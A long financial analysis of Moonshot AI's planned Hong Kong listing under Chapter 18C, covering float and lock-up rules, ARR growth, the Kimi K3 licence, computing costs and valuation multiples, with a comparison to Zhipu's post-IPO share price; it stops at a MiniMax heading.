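Chapter 18C divides applicants by revenue. A "commercial company" earned at least HK$250 million ($32 million) from its specialist technology in its latest audited year, as JD Supra's *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Welcomes Specialist Tech Companies Under New Chapter 18C* explains. A "pre-commercial company" earned less. HKEX originally required a market capitalisation of HK$6 billion for commercial companies and HK$10 billion for pre-commercial ones. A temporary change lowers these to HK$4 billion and HK$8 billion until 31 August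 2027.

| Requirement for a commercial company | Threshold | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Market capitalisation at listing | HK$4 billion | About HK$390 billion at a $50 billion valuation |
| Revenue in the latest audited year | HK$250 million | Audited figure unpublished; ARR of $200 million in April 2026 |
| Research and development | 15% of operating expenditure | Unpublished, but probably far higher |
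| Track record | Three financial years | Founded in March 2023 |

Moonshot meets the size requirement, with a valuation almost 100 times the minimum. It probably meets the revenue requirement too, although ARR can't substitute for a year of audited revenue. The track record requirement is the least certain. Moonshot's first three full calendar years are 2024, 2025 and 2026, so a listing in 2027 would follow all of them. To list in 2026, it would have had to count the partial year of 2023, and it is unclear whether the exchange would have accepted that.

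Until July, a company that met the exchange's ordinary financial tests had to list by the ordinary route. One of those tests requires a market capitalisation of at least HK$4 billion and annual revenue of at least HK$500 million ($64 million). The exchange now lets such companies choose Chapter 18C and exempts them from some of that chapter's conditions. For example, they don't need to show large investments from experienced independent investors or print a special warning on the prospectus.

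### Lock-ups

Chapter 18C bars founders, controlling shareholders and senior managers from selling their shares for 12 months after a commercial company lists, or 24 months if the company is pre-commercial. The exchange first proposed these periods in 2022 and kept them in the final rules. The Legal 500's *HKEx proposes new listing regime for specialist technology companies* summarised the proposed periods for controlling shareholders that year. The exchange considered relaxing the six-month lock-up on cornerstone investors but kept it, according to HKEX (2025).

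For Moonshot's other investors, mainland law matters more than the exchange's rules. For one year after a listing, China's Company Law bars shareholders from transferring shares issued before the public offering. By moving onshore, Moonshot has brought all its existing shareholders under this lock-up, including those who bought in the last private round. If it lists in March 2027, they can't sell until March 2028. Investors in offshore companies such as MiniMax don't face this statutory restriction.

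### How many shares the public must hold

The exchange requires part of a newly listed company to be in public hands. This public float excludes shares held by directors and by anyone who owns 10% or more of the company. For a company worth more than HK$30 billion, the float must be at least 10% of the shares or HK$4.5 billion worth of them, whichever is higher, according to Chambers' *New open market requirements and IPO offering mechanisms in Hong Kong*. HK$4.5 billion is only 1.2% of Moonshot's HK$390 billion valuation, so the 10% minimum applies.

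The table compares that minimum with the two reported sizes of the IPO. It assumes that Moonshot sells only new shares, all to the public, and that the IPO price equals the price in the last private round, with Moonshot valued at $50 billion before the IPO.

| What the $50 billion measures | Shares sold | Company's value after the IPO | Minimum public float | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after the IPO | $3 billion | $50 billion | $5.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
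| Value after the IPO | $5 billion | $50 billion | $5.0 billion | None |
| Value before the IPO | $3 billion | $53 billion | $5.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Value before the IPO | $5 billion | $55 billion | $5.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Selling $5 billion of shares would meet or nearly meet the requirement, while selling $3 billion would leave a large gap. That may be one reason for the $5 billion figure, although no report gives this reason. Moonshot also has ways to close the gap without selling more shares. With the CSRC's clearance, it can convert existing investors' shares into H-shares. Converted shares held by small outside shareholders would count as public even during their lock-up, but Alibaba's would not if it still owns at least 10% of the company. The exchange can also accept a lower percentage from a company worth well over HK$45 billion, and Moonshot is worth more than eight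 times that.

A Shanghai listing would reduce the public float Moonshot needs in Hong Kong. A mainland company that already has shares on another exchange needs a Hong Kong float of only 10% or HK$3 billion ($385 million), whichever is lower, and either size of IPO would easily exceed that. But Moonshot reportedly plans to list in Hong Kong first, so it couldn't use this rule on its first trading day. If it later listed in Shanghai, HKEX's *Ongoing Public Float Requirements* (2025) would require it to keep H-shares worth only HK$1 billion, or 5% of the relevant class, in public hands.

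Investors will be able to trade far fewer shares than the public float contains. The exchange has a separate test for this free float, which excludes shares under a lock-up. A company can pass it with only HK$600 million ($77 million) of tradable shares, about 0.15% of a company worth $50 billion. If Moonshot sells $3 billion of shares and cornerstone investors take half, only $1.5 billion, or 3% of the company, could change hands in the first six months, and trading in those shares would determine Moonshot's whole market capitalisation.

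### What the prospectus must disclose

Because Moonshot filed confidentially, the public may not see its accounts until the near-final prospectus appears, perhaps in February, though the company could choose to publish a draft sooner. Some respondents to the exchange's consultation objected that confidential filing leaves investors and analysts too little time. The exchange replied that the near-final prospectus is more reliable than an early draft, and it set no minimum period between that prospectus and the public offer.

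The prospectus must contain audited revenue for three financial years, and for part of 2026 if Moonshot lists by March. It will also show the company's losses, which may overstate how much cash it is using. Preferred shares that investors can make a company buy back often count as debt in its accounts. When the company's valuation rises, that debt rises too, and the accounts record the increase as a loss. Moonshot's valuation rose in 2026, so it could report a loss of billions of dollars that used no cash. The cash it spends on operations will be a better measure of how long its money will last.

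A Hong Kong prospectus also gives the share of revenue that comes from the largest customer and from the five largest combined. Moonshot's will show how much its income depends on a few big buyers of API access or on the hosting firms that share revenue from K3. The same figures for suppliers, along with the breakdown of its cost of sales and research spending, should give an idea of its computing costs. Alibaba and Tencent, both investors in Moonshot, rent out computing power, so the list of suppliers could show whether Moonshot spends some of the money they invested on their services.

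Moonshot must also disclose in its prospectus who controls the votes. The exchange allows some companies to give founders shares with extra votes, and in July it raised the maximum from 10 votes per share to 20 for companies worth at least HK$40 billion. A founder normally needs at least 10% of the company to have such shares, but the exchange may accept 5% if the stake is worth HK$4 billion or more. If Yang held 5% of Moonshot, he would have 34% of the votes at 10 votes per share and 51% at 20. It is not known whether Moonshot has asked for such an arrangement or how much of the company Yang will own after the restructuring.

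## Moonshot's revenue and what the price assumes

Moonshot has not published audited accounts, so outsiders know its sales mainly through annual recurring revenue (ARR), a figure it gives investors while raising money. ARR grew from about $100 million in March 2026 to about $1 billion in August. The $50 billion valuation is about 50 times the August figure. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on costs that Moonshot has not disclosed.

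### ARR from March to October 2026

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (ARR) passed $100 million in early March, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet Jiemian. Bloomberg put ARR at $200 million in April and $300 million in June, but Shanghai Securities News, quoted in TMTPost's *ARR破3亿美元，月之暗面估值增至315亿美元*, dates the $200 million mark to May. 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* that Moonshot disclosed the $300 million figure to investors during talks on the summer round.

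Sales jumped after K3 came out in July. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had told investors its ARR passed $1 billion in August, according to a summary in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026). The company planned to reach $2 billion by the end of the year.

| Date in 2026 | ARR | Equivalent monthly income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Over $100 million | $8 million | CnTechPost |
| April | $200 million | $17 million | Bloomberg |
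| Mid-June | Over $300 million | $25 million | 李 |
| August | Over $1 billion | $83 million | 杨 |
| Early October | $1 billion | $83 million | Al Bayan |
| December (target) | $2 billion | $167 million | 杨; Al Bayan |

In October, Al Bayan carried a Bloomberg report and gave Moonshot's current revenue figure as $1 billion, no higher than in August. Bloomberg may have reused the August number. If it didn't, growth had almost stopped. Counting from August, revenue would need to grow 19% a month to reach Moonshot's December target, far less than the growth of about 80% a month between mid-June and August. If the $1 billion figure was still current in early October, revenue would need to grow almost 30% a month from then. No later figure seems to have come out.

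### How a run rate can mislead

LatePost explains that companies use ARR to mean two things. Annual recurring revenue traditionally counts software subscriptions, which bring in a fairly steady sum each month. Annual run rate scales up all recent income to a full year, including income from API use and one-off projects. Most of Moonshot's ARR must be run rate, because API use accounts for over 70% of its revenue.

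ARR is usually one month's income multiplied by 12, so a customer who leaves quickly can distort it. Suppose a software company tries K3 in August, spends $1 million and moves to a cheaper model in September. It adds $12 million to Moonshot's August ARR but only $1 million to the year's revenue. A price cut can also distort ARR. If Moonshot halved its API prices and usage did not rise, its API ARR would immediately halve.

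A company can also calculate ARR from a period shorter than a month. The day after K3's release, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on social media that ARR from business customers had risen several-fold, with the largest one-day increase in the company's history. Zhang can only have based this claim on a day or two of sales or on newly signed contracts. It is unclear which period Moonshot used for the $1 billion figure.

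The ARR figures allow a rough estimate of Moonshot's 2026 revenue. If monthly revenue was $5 million in January and rose smoothly between the reported figures, the company took in about $130 million in the seven months to July. The full-year total would be about $550 million if revenue stayed at August's level for the rest of the year, or about $740 million if it climbed steadily to the December target. The $50 billion valuation is therefore roughly 70 to 90 times estimated 2026 revenue, compared with 50 times ARR.

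The prospectus may show even lower revenue. If Moonshot uses accounts to 30 September, the same estimate gives revenue of about $300 million for the nine months. Its bankers will have to persuade investors that the latest months are a better guide than the full audited period.

### Subscriptions and API sales

In June the API's share of revenue was still rising, according to 李. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026) reported a similar share three weeks later. Chatbot subscriptions and everything else therefore accounted for less than $90 million of the $300 million ARR.

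Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said in a speech reported by 李 that API revenue and the number of paying users abroad had each grown 400%, or fivefold. He also said Moonshot's products had reached more than 200 countries and regions, and that important business customers were coming from industries such as finance, manufacturing and healthcare. The report of his remarks doesn't give the period of that growth or the share of revenue from abroad, and Moonshot could still be dependent on China if the growth started from a small base.

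API customers pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Moonshot charges $3 for every million tokens K3 reads and $15 for every million it writes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A long programming job in which K3 reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $7.50 before any discounts. These prices are close to those of Anthropic's Sonnet models, and *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* takes them as a sign that Moonshot thinks it can charge more than other Chinese developers.

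### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. Publishing the weights made Kimi better known, especially among programmers abroad. K2's licence required only that large commercial products display the model's name. K3's licence keeps that rule and adds a condition for hosting firms.

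The text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page divides users as follows:

- A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months.
- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
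- Neither condition applies to a company's internal use, or to anyone who reaches K3 through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosting partners.

The $20 million threshold applies to all the revenue of the hosting firm and its affiliates, not just income from K3, so a large cloud company would need an agreement even if K3 brought it only $1,000 a year. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The licence doesn't specify a percentage, so the 30% share that Moonshot has sought is negotiable.

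Many users will still pay Moonshot nothing. A bank of any size can run K3 on its own servers for its staff without owing a fee. A company that builds K3 into a coding tool doesn't count as a hosting firm if its customers get the finished tool and not general access to the model. It would owe Moonshot a fee only if it or an affiliate also sold model access.

A share of a hosting firm's revenue can be worth as much to Moonshot as selling access directly. If a customer pays another company $7.50 for the programming job and Moonshot gets 30%, it receives $2.25 and pays nothing for computing. If Moonshot does the job itself, it receives the full $7.50 but must pay for the computing. It then earns more than $2.25 only if the computing costs less than $5.25, which is a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service) above 30%.

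Under the older licences, hosting firms could charge less than Moonshot and owe it nothing. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies were offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and most charged the same as Moonshot, according to Willison. Hosting firms that must share revenue have less room to cut prices, though these companies may have matched Moonshot's price simply because demand was high.

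### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

American cloud companies are the largest potential source of licence income. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) cited three people familiar with the talks as saying that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of revenue from K3-related services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. The talks were at an early stage, and one source said the companies had yet to agree on how to divide revenue, who would have access to data and how to audit token use. Without an audit, Moonshot would have to trust the cloud companies' own figures for what they owed it.

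Microsoft's cloud customers can already use K3, but Moonshot doesn't need a deal with Microsoft for that. The hosting firm Fireworks AI brought the model to Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, in late July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft's catalogue page, *FW-Kimi-K3*, describes the service as a non-Microsoft product and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems.

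Reuters' sources said Moonshot has signed agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services provider, announced a revenue-sharing deal in July without disclosing the split. China Money Network reported that the talks with the three American companies were continuing in early September, and none of them seems to have announced an agreement since.

A deal would affect the valuation only if it led to very large sales. To earn $500 million a year from a 30% share, Moonshot would need the cloud companies to sell about $1.7 billion of K3 services a year, well above Moonshot's own ARR in August. That is possible, since large companies mostly buy AI models through their cloud provider. But Interconnected points out that the American government could block a contract with Moonshot more easily than a free download.

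### Computing capacity and costs

Leung reports in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that demand for K3 surged within 48 hours of its release. On the evening of 19 July, Moonshot stopped accepting new users. LatePost reported that the company had paused new subscriptions to keep its computing power for existing paying customers. By early September, LatePost referred to the pause in the past tense but did not say when subscriptions had reopened.

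Moonshot had also run short of computing power after releasing K2.5 in January. It soon had to tighten limits on API use, and some business customers offered tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepaid guarantees to get priority, according to CnTechPost. These shortages suggest that a lack of computing power has held back Moonshot's sales more than a lack of customers has. Moonshot can't double its ARR without getting many more chips, using its existing ones more efficiently or leaving more of the work to hosting firms. American export controls make it harder to get more chips.

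A conventional software company can add a customer at almost no cost, while every request to K3 uses computing time. K3 activates only about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which reduces the calculation needed, but a server must still keep the whole model in memory. The published weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so storing them takes at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot can spread the cost of those chips over many customers' requests, which makes serving K3 much cheaper for a busy provider than for a company running its own copy.

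Moonshot also has to pay to train each new model, about one every three months in 2026, before that model brings in any revenue. It has not disclosed its training costs. China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) lists gross margins, customer retention and infrastructure spending among the figures investors will look for once the accounts are public.

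Competitors could force Moonshot to lower its prices while these costs stay the same. DeepSeek sells its models far below American prices. Alibaba, one of Moonshot's main shareholders, has its own new open model and is seeking a share of revenue from its major users, according to Reuters. If the $7.50 programming job costs Moonshot $4.50 in computing, the gross margin is 40%. A 20% price cut would reduce that to 25%, and a 40% cut would eliminate it.

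### The multiple and the growth it requires

The table compares each valuation with the latest ARR reported at the time, except in the last row, which uses the December target.

| Round and date | Valuation | ARR | Revenue multiple on ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| May round | $20 billion post-money | $200 million | 100 |
| Summer round, before new money | $31.5 billion | $300 million | 105 |
| Summer round, after new money | $35 billion | $300 million | 117 |
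| Last round, as planned in July | $50 billion | $300 million | 167 |
| Last round, as reported in October | $50 billion | $1 billion | 50 |
| Same price, on the December target | $50 billion | $2 billion | 25 |

The multiple fell from 167 to 50 because sales rose while the price stayed the same. Moonshot was already seeking a $50 billion valuation in July, before the $1 billion figure was known. Investors may have expected much of the increase, since they would have heard about K3's early sales, and they may have doubted that all of the new revenue would last.

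A multiple of 50 can make sense only if revenue grows much larger. Take six times yearly revenue as an ordinary price for a mature software company, and suppose that such a company keeps 20% of its revenue as net profit. Its shares then cost 30 times its yearly profit. Suppose also that investors who buy Moonshot at $50 billion want a return of 15% a year for five years, that the company pays no dividends and that it issues no new shares. The calculation has two steps:

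- value needed after five years = $50 billion × 1.15⁵ = about $101 billion
- yearly revenue needed = value needed ÷ (30 × net profit margin)

With a 20% margin, Moonshot would need revenue of about $16.8 billion in the fifth year. The table also shows the revenue needed at lower and higher margins, with the company still valued at 30 times profit.

| Net profit margin in year five | Revenue multiple in year five | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from $1 billion | Yearly growth from $2 billion |
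|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | $33.5 billion | 102% | 76% |
| 20% | 6 | $16.8 billion | 76% | 53% |
| 30% | 9 | $11.2 billion | 62% | 41% |

Growth would probably be fastest at the start. Moonshot's revenue could grow from $1 billion to $16.8 billion if it tripled in the first year, doubled in the second and then grew by 60%, 40% and 25%. Tripling in the first year is conceivable, given that ARR grew tenfold between March and August. The later growth is harder to believe, because Moonshot would have to keep adding billions of dollars in sales each year against competitors that also release new models every few months.

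The growth Moonshot needs depends on its profit margin. If it keeps only 10% of its revenue as profit, it has to double its sales every year for five years. Issuing new shares would raise the revenue needed further. Moonshot sold 10% of itself in the summer round alone. If the number of shares grows by a quarter over the five years, the revenue needed at a 20% margin rises from $16.8 billion to about $21 billion.

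### The dispute over the price

Dina argued in July that open-weight AI is proving a hard way to make money. In September, TMTPost columnist 新立场Pro asked in *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* why a company with $300 million in ARR was still chasing investors for money, and judged that Kimi was becoming less like Anthropic. That figure was already out of date, since Moonshot's ARR had passed $1 billion in August. LatePost still expects Moonshot to keep raising funds, on the reasoning that each additional sale requires more computing power.

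No named investor from the last round seems to have defended the price. The public case for it comes mostly from Moonshot's own executives, Zhang and Huang, who point to rapid growth in sales to businesses and abroad. Some outside support comes from Martin Roberge, an analyst at the investment bank Canaccord Genuity, who described K3 as a cost-effective alternative for users, according to China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong with Kimi K3* (2026). But Roberge was discussing competition between models, not the value of Moonshot's shares.

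Moonshot expects its ARR to double again, to $2 billion, as interest in subscriptions and the API keeps rising, according to unnamed people cited in the Bloomberg report that 杨 summarised. If the price stayed at $50 billion, the multiple on ARR would then fall to 25. The jump in sales since June is good evidence that customers will pay for a model whose weights are free to download, but much weaker evidence of future profit, because Moonshot could reach $2 billion in ARR while spending more than that on computing.

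## Zhipu and its share price since listing

Zhipu, a Beijing developer of AI models, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It has had to publish the kind of accounts that Moonshot still keeps private. Its share price reached more than 25 times the offer price on 22 June, then fell 88% by 27 November.

### The company and its customers

Zhipu began in 2019 as a start-up incubated at Tsinghua University (Caixin Global, 2025). It listed under the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology and changed that name to Z.AI in July 2026 (HKEX, *Change of Company English Name*, 2026). Its Chinese name and stock code, 02513, stayed the same. Its GLM models compete with Kimi, particularly in programming, and their weights are often free to download.

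By June 2025 more than 8,000 institutions were using Zhipu's models, according to the prospectus summary on etnet, a Hong Kong financial site. Zhipu ranked second overall in the Chinese market for general-purpose language models in 2024, with 6.6% of revenue. The market was still small and divided among many companies.

In 2025 Zhipu earned 74% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Its newer business sells API access and a subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan, which had over 242,000 paying developers. Zhipu raised the plan's price by 30% in February 2026. By March it was charging 83% more for API calls than at the end of 2025, but it still reported more demand than its computing power could meet, much as Moonshot did after K2.5.

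### The January 2026 IPO

Zhipu sold 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each and raised about HK$4.35 billion ($557 million), according to Linklaters (2026), its legal adviser. In February the banks used an option to sell 5.6 million more at the same price, according to a notice from Knowledge Atlas Technology. That brought the total raised to HK$5 billion ($641 million) for 9.65% of the company.

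Press reports value Zhipu at HK$51.2 billion or HK$51.8 billion at the offer price, depending on whether they include the extra shares. Both figures are about $6.6 billion, a little over 60 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is more than seven times as high, but it is a similar multiple of revenue, at roughly 70 to 90 times the company's estimated 2026 revenue.

Zhipu was making heavy losses when investors bought its shares. It had a net loss of 2.96 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million yuan in 2024, according to prospectus figures published by uSMART, an online broker. In the first half of 2025 it lost another 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million.

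Eleven cornerstone investors bought HK$2.98 billion of shares, about 70% of the original offering, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments* lists JSC International Investment Fund, Taikang Life Insurance, GF Fund Management and Hillhouse among them. Members of the public applied for more than 1,000 times as many shares as were set aside for them, though applicants in popular offerings often ask for far more than they expect to get. Zhipu's founders and their partnerships remained the largest group of shareholders, with about 30%.

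### The first results as a listed company

Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The margin and API business figures below come from 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan |
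| Share of revenue from the API business | 15.2% | 86.5% |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% |
| Gross margin of the API business | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| Research and development | 1,595 million yuan | 2,131 million yuan |
| Net loss | 2,358 million yuan | 2,072 million yuan |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752 million yuan | 1,964 million yuan |

The API business became profitable before counting research costs, but the overall gross margin fell because API sales now make up most of the revenue and earn less per yuan than installing models for customers. The adjusted loss, which excludes items such as staff share awards and changes in the book value of financial instruments, grew by 12%, so the smaller net loss doesn't mean the business itself came closer to profit. Gross profit rose by 156 million yuan, while research spending rose by 537 million.

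Zhipu's API margin is probably the best available clue to Moonshot's costs, since both companies sell similar models by the token. At the same 24.6% margin, Moonshot would keep about $1.85 of the $7.50 programming job described earlier, less than the $2.25 it could get from a hosting firm. But K3 is larger and more expensive than Zhipu's model, so Moonshot's margin could be quite different.

Zhipu's growth depends increasingly on its biggest customers. Daily use by the ten largest rose 98-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, while total token use rose a little over 40-fold. The average API price doubled over that period, so the growth did not come from discounts.

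Sales rose even faster after June. Management put the platform's ARR at $1.6 billion in August, up from $1 billion in early July, according to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Zhipu bases the figure on August alone, which implies revenue of about $133 million (900 million yuan) that month, almost as much as in the whole first half. Zhipu does not have to publish its next results until the end of March 2027, about when Moonshot hopes to list.

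### Share price and market capitalisation

Zhipu has had no share split or bonus issue, either of which would make its share prices from different months impossible to compare directly. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) for January lists a face value of 0.1 yuan per share, as does the company's return for November, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026).

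Zhipu issued extra IPO shares in February, though, and then sold 19.8 million new shares in July, as announced in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), and 22 million in September, according to 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). Together these increased the number of shares by 11%. The table uses the number in issue on each date, including 224.5 million unlisted shares.

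| Date in 2026 | Share price | Shares in issue | Market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January, offer price | HK$116.20 | 440.2 million | HK$51 billion ($6.6 billion) |
| 22 June, highest price of the day | HK$2,980 | 445.8 million | HK$1,329 billion ($170 billion) |
| 8 July, close | HK$1,825 | 445.8 million | HK$814 billion ($104 billion) |
| 31 August, close | HK$1,195 | 465.6 million | HK$556 billion ($71 billion) |
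| 11 September, close | HK$793 | 465.6 million | HK$369 billion ($47 billion) |
| 13 November, during trading | HK$412.20 | 487.6 million | HK$201 billion ($26 billion) |
| 27 November, during trading | HK$350.40 | 487.6 million | HK$171 billion ($22 billion) |

The last price comes from 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026), which reported that the shares rose almost 20% that day. They must therefore have closed at about HK$293 the day before, a tenth of their June peak. Anyone who bought in the IPO still had about three times their money on 27 November. The shares rose another 20% in early trading on 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026).

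The $50 billion valuation Moonshot began seeking in July looked modest then beside Zhipu's. Zhipu was worth about 104 times its ARR on 8 July and 45 times at the end of August. On 27 November it was worth about 14 times its August ARR, and its ARR may have grown since August. At that multiple, Moonshot's $1 billion of ARR would support a valuation of $14 billion. Its bankers can no longer use Zhipu's share price to justify $50 billion, though Moonshot could deserve a higher multiple if it is growing faster.

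### How few tradable shares magnify price moves

Only about 17.4 million Zhipu shares, or 3.9% of the company, were available to trade in the first six months after listing. Cornerstone investors held about 25.6 million of the 43 million IPO shares and could not sell them until July. Earlier investors held another 178 million H-shares, which they had converted from unlisted shares. These should be subject to the one-year lock-up under mainland law, like Moonshot's existing shares.

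Suppose a company has 10 million shares priced at $10, but only 400,000 are tradable. A fund wants to buy 100,000, which is 1% of the company but a quarter of the tradable shares. If it has to bid up to $14 to find enough sellers, it spends at most $1.4 million, and the company's market capitalisation rises by $40 million. A fund that needs to sell quickly can push the price down just as far.

Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 42% on 22 June, which added about HK$390 billion to its market capitalisation and took it to about HK$1.3 trillion. All of its tradable shares were worth only about HK$52 billion at the day's highest price, so most of the market capitalisation was in shares that their owners could not have sold.

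A small number of tradable shares makes price moves larger but doesn't determine their direction. It also explains less of the price movement later in the year. By September about 85 million shares, 17% of Zhipu, could be traded, yet daily moves of 10% or more continued. On 13 November investors had traded HK$3.2 billion of shares by early afternoon, according to 东方财富网's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026). At that day's prices this was roughly 7 million shares, or about 9% of those available. Much of the trading must have come from people who held the shares only briefly.

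If the one-year lock-up applies as expected, the next large release of shares will come on 8 January 2027, when the 178 million converted shares become tradable, apart from any with longer restrictions, such as the founders'. The number of tradable shares could then triple about two months before Moonshot's planned listing. It would be the first chance to sell for early investors, who paid far less than HK$350 a share and could not sell at the June peak.

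### What moved the price

The June rise has the clearest cause. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, connected a jump on 15 June to the release of GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download. Zhipu was offering a subscription at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans to win programmers put off by rising American prices. Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*, reported that the company's market capitalisation passed HK$1 trillion a week later, by which time the model had come second in a ranking for web development.

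Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in mid-August, but on 18 August 第一财经 reported that Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares were falling. It said this was because investors had more AI companies to choose from and would no longer pay extra for the first two to list. This explanation is market commentary and difficult to test, but it matters for Moonshot because its listing would give investors another company to choose from.

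The approaching end of the cornerstone investors' lock-up on 8 July worried investors. On 2 July Zhipu's market capitalisation fell below HK$800 billion, which 第一财经 linked to the expected release of shares the following week. The cornerstone investors had good reason to sell, since their shares had risen in value from HK$2.98 billion to about HK$47 billion. But the price fell about 40% from its peak before they could sell any. On 8 July it closed at HK$1,825, above its average for the previous five trading days.

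The next morning Zhipu announced it was selling new shares at HK$1,588, a 13% discount. The sale was not a complete surprise, because The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026) had reported on 24 June that the company was considering one. The further fall in July could have come from the new shares, cornerstone investors selling, or both, but there is no public record of who sold.

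Moonshot may have caused part of the decline. Zhipu's shares fell more than 16% on 17 July, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026), around the time Moonshot released K3. Other AI shares in Hong Kong also fell, as one would expect if a strong new competitor had appeared. The timing suggests a link but is weak evidence, because Zhipu's share sale was only a week earlier.

The fall in early September is harder to explain. Zhipu reported its fivefold revenue growth on 31 August and joined the MSCI China index, which many investment funds copy, after the close that day, according to 东方财富网. Its shares then lost a third of their value in nine trading days. Investors may have sold because they expected Zhipu to issue more shares, though nothing confirms this. Zhipu had promised in July not to do so for 60 days after the sale closed. On the planned timetable, that promise expired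 on 11 September, and Zhipu agreed to a new sale on 12 September.

The shares fell by as much as 10.5% on 14 September, the first trading day after the announcement, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026).

Most explanations for the moves in November are weak. On the morning of 24 November, the shares rose 15% and then fell to 3% below the previous day's close. TMTPost mentioned the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the expansion of a Hong Kong technology index as relevant news, but neither easily explains both a rise and a fall. The 10% drop on 20 November came on a bad day for technology shares across Asia, according to other headlines carried with 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). The reports of the rises on 27 November and 4 December give no cause, but MiniMax's shares also rose sharply on both days, so the reason probably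 wasn't news about Zhipu alone.

### Raising money after the IPO

Zhipu had spent over 93% of its IPO money by 30 June, less than six months after listing. Its high share price then allowed it to raise HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) in July for 4.25% of its shares, more than six times what it had received in the IPO for 9.65%.

In September Zhipu sold 4.5% of its shares at HK$714 for HK$15.7 billion ($2 billion), only half as much as the earlier share sale raised. It also borrowed 20.14 billion yuan ($3 billion) through a convertible bond, which pays no interest but which lenders can exchange for shares at HK$892.50. *智谱以零息+溢价转股形式融资50亿美元* (吕, 2026) reports that the money is mainly for the next GLM model and the computing power it needs.

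The bond is due in 2027. Its holders have no reason to convert it while the shares trade far below HK$892.50, so Zhipu may have to repay about $3 billion in cash, more than 20 times its revenue for the first half of 2026. Zhipu could probably repay it with the money it raised in July and September, but would then have much less for research.

Investors who bought Zhipu shares after the IPO for HK$1,588 in July had lost 78% of their money by 27 November, and those who paid HK$714 in September had lost about half. Investors in Moonshot's last private round face a similar risk during their one-year lock-up.

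### The plan to list in Shanghai

Zhipu also wants to issue shares on Shanghai's STAR Market. A Zhipu AI notice put the proposal on the agenda of the company's annual meeting on 22 June, the day the share price peaked. Its Hong Kong shares fell when the plan first became public, according to Reuters headlines collected in Stockopedia's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Share News*. New shares reduce existing owners' stakes, which may explain the fall.

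Shareholders probably approved the plan, since a name change on the same agenda took effect in July. Zhipu does not seem to have announced any progress since then, and its November return lists no shares trading on a mainland exchange.

Because of the delay, the plan would dilute existing shareholders more. Zhipu would have given up 1.2% of the company if it had raised $2 billion at its June peak, but would give up more than 8% to raise the same sum at the price on 27 November. Moonshot would face the same problem if its shares fell between a Hong Kong listing and a later one in Shanghai.

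## MiniMax and its share price since listing

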